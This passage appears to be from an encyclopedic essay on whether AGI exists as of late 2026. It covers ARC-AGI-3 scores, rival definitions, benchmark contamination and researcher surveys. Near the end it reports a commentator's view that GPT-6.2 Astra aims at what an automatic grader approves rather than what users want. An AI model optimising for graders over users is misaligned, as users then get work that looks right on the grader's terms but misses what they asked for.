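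The AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. An older proposal, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, measures the share of ordinary paid jobs a machine can do. This is close to the definition of AGI as a machine that does people's cognitive work, but the test is far harder to run than an exam.

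In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced it, and Astra only helped check it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. That warning is right about Astra, but it matters less to whether AGI is possible, because if several programs could together do all the work, another program might pass each job to the right one.

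### Learning unfamiliar games

The most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games before their launch in March 2026, and people can solve all of them. An AI system scores high only if it solves the games in few actions compared with a typical person.

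The best AI model at the launch scored about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 per cent that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Less than two months later Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

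| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The later figures come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the standard scores.

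The two setups differ in their harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness lets the model use its maker's own memory tools, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense old material in long games. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported.

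The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what machines can do. An AGI is a whole machine, including whatever software handles its memory, and human players aren't made to forget their reasoning after each move. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

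With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. In another setup, where Astra could write and run code, it played a game that had a maze, guards, moving patrols and fighting, none of which it had been told about. It wrote a program to find paths, added rules for fighting, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

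This weakens any argument that an algorithm can only follow possibilities its programmers laid out for it. It does much less to weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model complex systems, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which makes them what they call logic systems. ARC Prize says that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was one.

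Faisal says its next test, planned for early 2027, will require coming up with new ideas instead of using known ones. David Deutsch thinks training can't produce that ability.

### Which definition?

The same systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors proposed measuring AGI against the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and made each worth up to ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

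GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Such a gap is easy to miss in a total score, because a machine that was perfect at everything else would score 90 and still forget a client's instructions by the next day. Developers get round this by giving a model notes or very long inputs to reread. Hendrycks and his co-authors think these workarounds hide the weakness. On that view, the software that condensed Astra's old material during the games would also hide it, even though the software worked.

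In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. They defined it as competence across many fields, with reasonable depth in each. Their definition does not require perfection, a humanlike way of thinking or mastery of every field, which no individual person has either. They also cited an experiment in which judges held five-minute conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5 and took the model for the person 73 per cent of the time, a result that comes close to meeting Turing's own test.

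According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI earlier still, to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt anything asked of them in words. He separates how general a system is from how good it is, so an early chatbot counts as general even though it was bad at most things, and a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic.

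That distinction is useful, but it sets the bar for AGI too low for the question of what is possible in principle. People who doubted that a machine could do an accountant's work doubted that it could do the work well. ARC Prize sets a demanding standard, requiring that a system be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, holds that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Efficiency matters a great deal to whether a machine learns as people do, but a machine that learned accountancy inefficiently could still do an accountant's work.

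Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. Taken literally, this is no objection to calling Astra an AGI, since an AGI only has to match people. He also complains that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is a real objection if he is right.

### Is AGI undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that these disputes can't be resolved because the word has no meaning until someone states which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the machine may use. In his notation, the generality of a system *A* is

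*G*(*A*) = E[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

where τ is a task drawn at random from a stated distribution, Π is the score on that task, *B* is the budget of time, memory and other resources, and E means the average.

Suppose that a system scores 95 per cent on jobs it can finish in one sitting and 40 per cent on jobs that depend on months of experience with a client. In an office where nine jobs in ten are of the short kind, its average is

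0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5

If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 67.5. With a pass mark of 80, the same system counts as an AGI in the first office but not in the second.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can remove AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what counts as small. Swapping one task in a hundred can't move an average by more than one percentage point, so it affects only systems that were already close to the pass mark, as with any exam. But if a system fails whenever a question has an unfamiliar form, slightly rewording every task could make its score collapse, and that would be a real defect in the system.

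Majumdar is right that "AGI has arrived" means very little unless the speaker names the tasks. This doesn't show that AGI is impossible or that the question is meaningless. He observes that people are not general in his formal sense either, because their competence also depends on the tasks they are used to. But AGI only has to match people at the work they do, which can be specified at least roughly, for example by listing occupations. Majumdar also proves that no procedure can certify, for every possible program, whether it is an AGI. Employers face the same limit when they assess job applicants, and they manage by using references and a trial period.

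### Ordinary work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Performance in games is poor evidence that a system meets this definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test based on professional tasks.

Better evidence came with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. One test asks models to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the new model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. This is a hard standard, since a system with an independent 91 per cent chance of being right on each attempt would score only about 62 per cent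 (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). But an accountant who got one figure in eleven wrong, and didn't know which, would need someone to check every figure.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. He thinks it is too good at producing what an automatic grader would approve. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. His finding also fits the difficulty, shared by most routes to AGI, of knowing what to aim for.

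On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 can do a large part of people's cognitive work. Someone who reads the definition of AGI as requiring most of that work has a respectable case that AGI exists. The systems don't yet do all of it, so they leave the question open on the stricter reading, which requires all of it.

### Sceptics and contaminated tests

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who disputes the scaling laws, rejected Huang's claim by pointing to a test he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test lists ten very different tasks, and a system that completed eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from modest ones, such as learning a new video game within hours, to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Failing the test would be only weak evidence against generality, because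 nearly every human would fail it too.

Marcus's more general complaint is that these models often go wrong when a problem differs from what they were trained on. In a 2025 lecture he gave examples such as a picture with five hands when the user had asked for three. Individual failures of this kind tend to disappear, as the history of ARC-AGI-3 shows, but the general weakness may persist. Marcus wants hybrid systems with specialised parts, while Yann LeCun wants machines that learn world models. Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" seemed to favour simply adding computation, has praised Marcus for seeing the limits of language models early, according to R&D World. All three think the industry has committed to the wrong approach, or to too few approaches, but none argues that AGI is impossible.

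Landgrebe and Smith think artificial general intelligence is impossible, and in their 2026 paper they dismiss high test scores as largely due to contamination. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data, so that a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. They point to SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems designed to resist this. The best models scored only about 23 per cent on it, compared with over 70 per cent on an older set that was more exposed to contamination.

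The comparison was reasonable when the figures were new, but OpenAI later reported that the best score had risen to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It also judged about 30 per cent of the tasks to be broken. If broken tasks always rejected correct solutions, good programming could score at most about 70 per cent, and something else would have to explain the rest of the 80.3. Some tests may be too lenient, or a model may have seen the expected answer.

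A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the model passed every broken task and that none of those passes deserves any credit. It still solved 50.3 of every 100 tasks in the set, all of them among the 70 sound ones:

50.3 / 70 ≈ 72%

Flawed tasks therefore can't account for the rise from 23 per cent. Some of it might have come from sound tasks appearing in the training data, since anything on the public internet can end up there.

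High scores on unpublished tests are harder to dismiss. ARC Prize runs a competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, using puzzles it has never published. The winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026. The winning program ran without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The program can't have memorised the answers, but its makers could prepare it for puzzles of this general kind, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with an unforeseen kind of problem.

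### What researchers believe

Surveys of researchers go back decades, but their questions differ too much for the answers to form a single series.

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the original summer project. Participants were asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, nearly the wording of the Dartmouth conjecture. Of the 123 who answered, 41 per cent chose "never" and 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years".

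Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition in their survey of 2012 and 2013, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. Only 4 per cent said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 per cent, while 16.5 per cent said that it would never reach 90 per cent. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 80 fellows of the main American AI society about the more demanding goal of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and a quarter answered "never".

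The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as respondents' opinions do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, although a machine that could do all the tasks could presumably do all the jobs. The survey asked for dates and probabilities and didn't offer "never" as an answer, so "never" has become less common in recent results partly because of how the question is now asked.

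Sceptics often cite a report that the same American society, the AAAI, published in March 2025. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. They answered before any of the results of 2026, and the question covered only scaling, so a respondent could give that answer and still be sure that some other method will work.

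In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a question that bears more directly on whether AGI is possible. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as a system that outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 20 per cent covers wars, bans, slow progress and disagreement within the panel, as well as the chance that AGI is impossible.

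### From "can it be done?" to "is this it?"

Until about the 1990s the main dispute was whether a machine could think at all, and Dreyfus, Lucas, Searle and Penrose all wrote for readers who considered that question open. Goertzel recalled that during that decade's slump in AI funding, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". By the 2010s researchers were mostly arguing about dates. Sam Altman said in December 2026 that most people had still thought AI out of reach when ChatGPT appeared four years earlier (ETV Bharat, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). That may be true of the public, but most of the AI researchers in the surveys had thought it distant rather than out of reach.

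The newest dispute is whether AGI already exists, which depends on both what machines can do and how AGI is defined. Musser notes that people once redrew the boundary after each success, in chess or in Go, to exclude machines, while the leading companies now have reasons to erase it, though not all of them do. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, still described AGI in November as a long-term goal and said that nobody agrees on a definition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Brockman had said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI. By November, the best listed scores of the two companies' models on ARC-AGI-3 were less than one percentage point apart.
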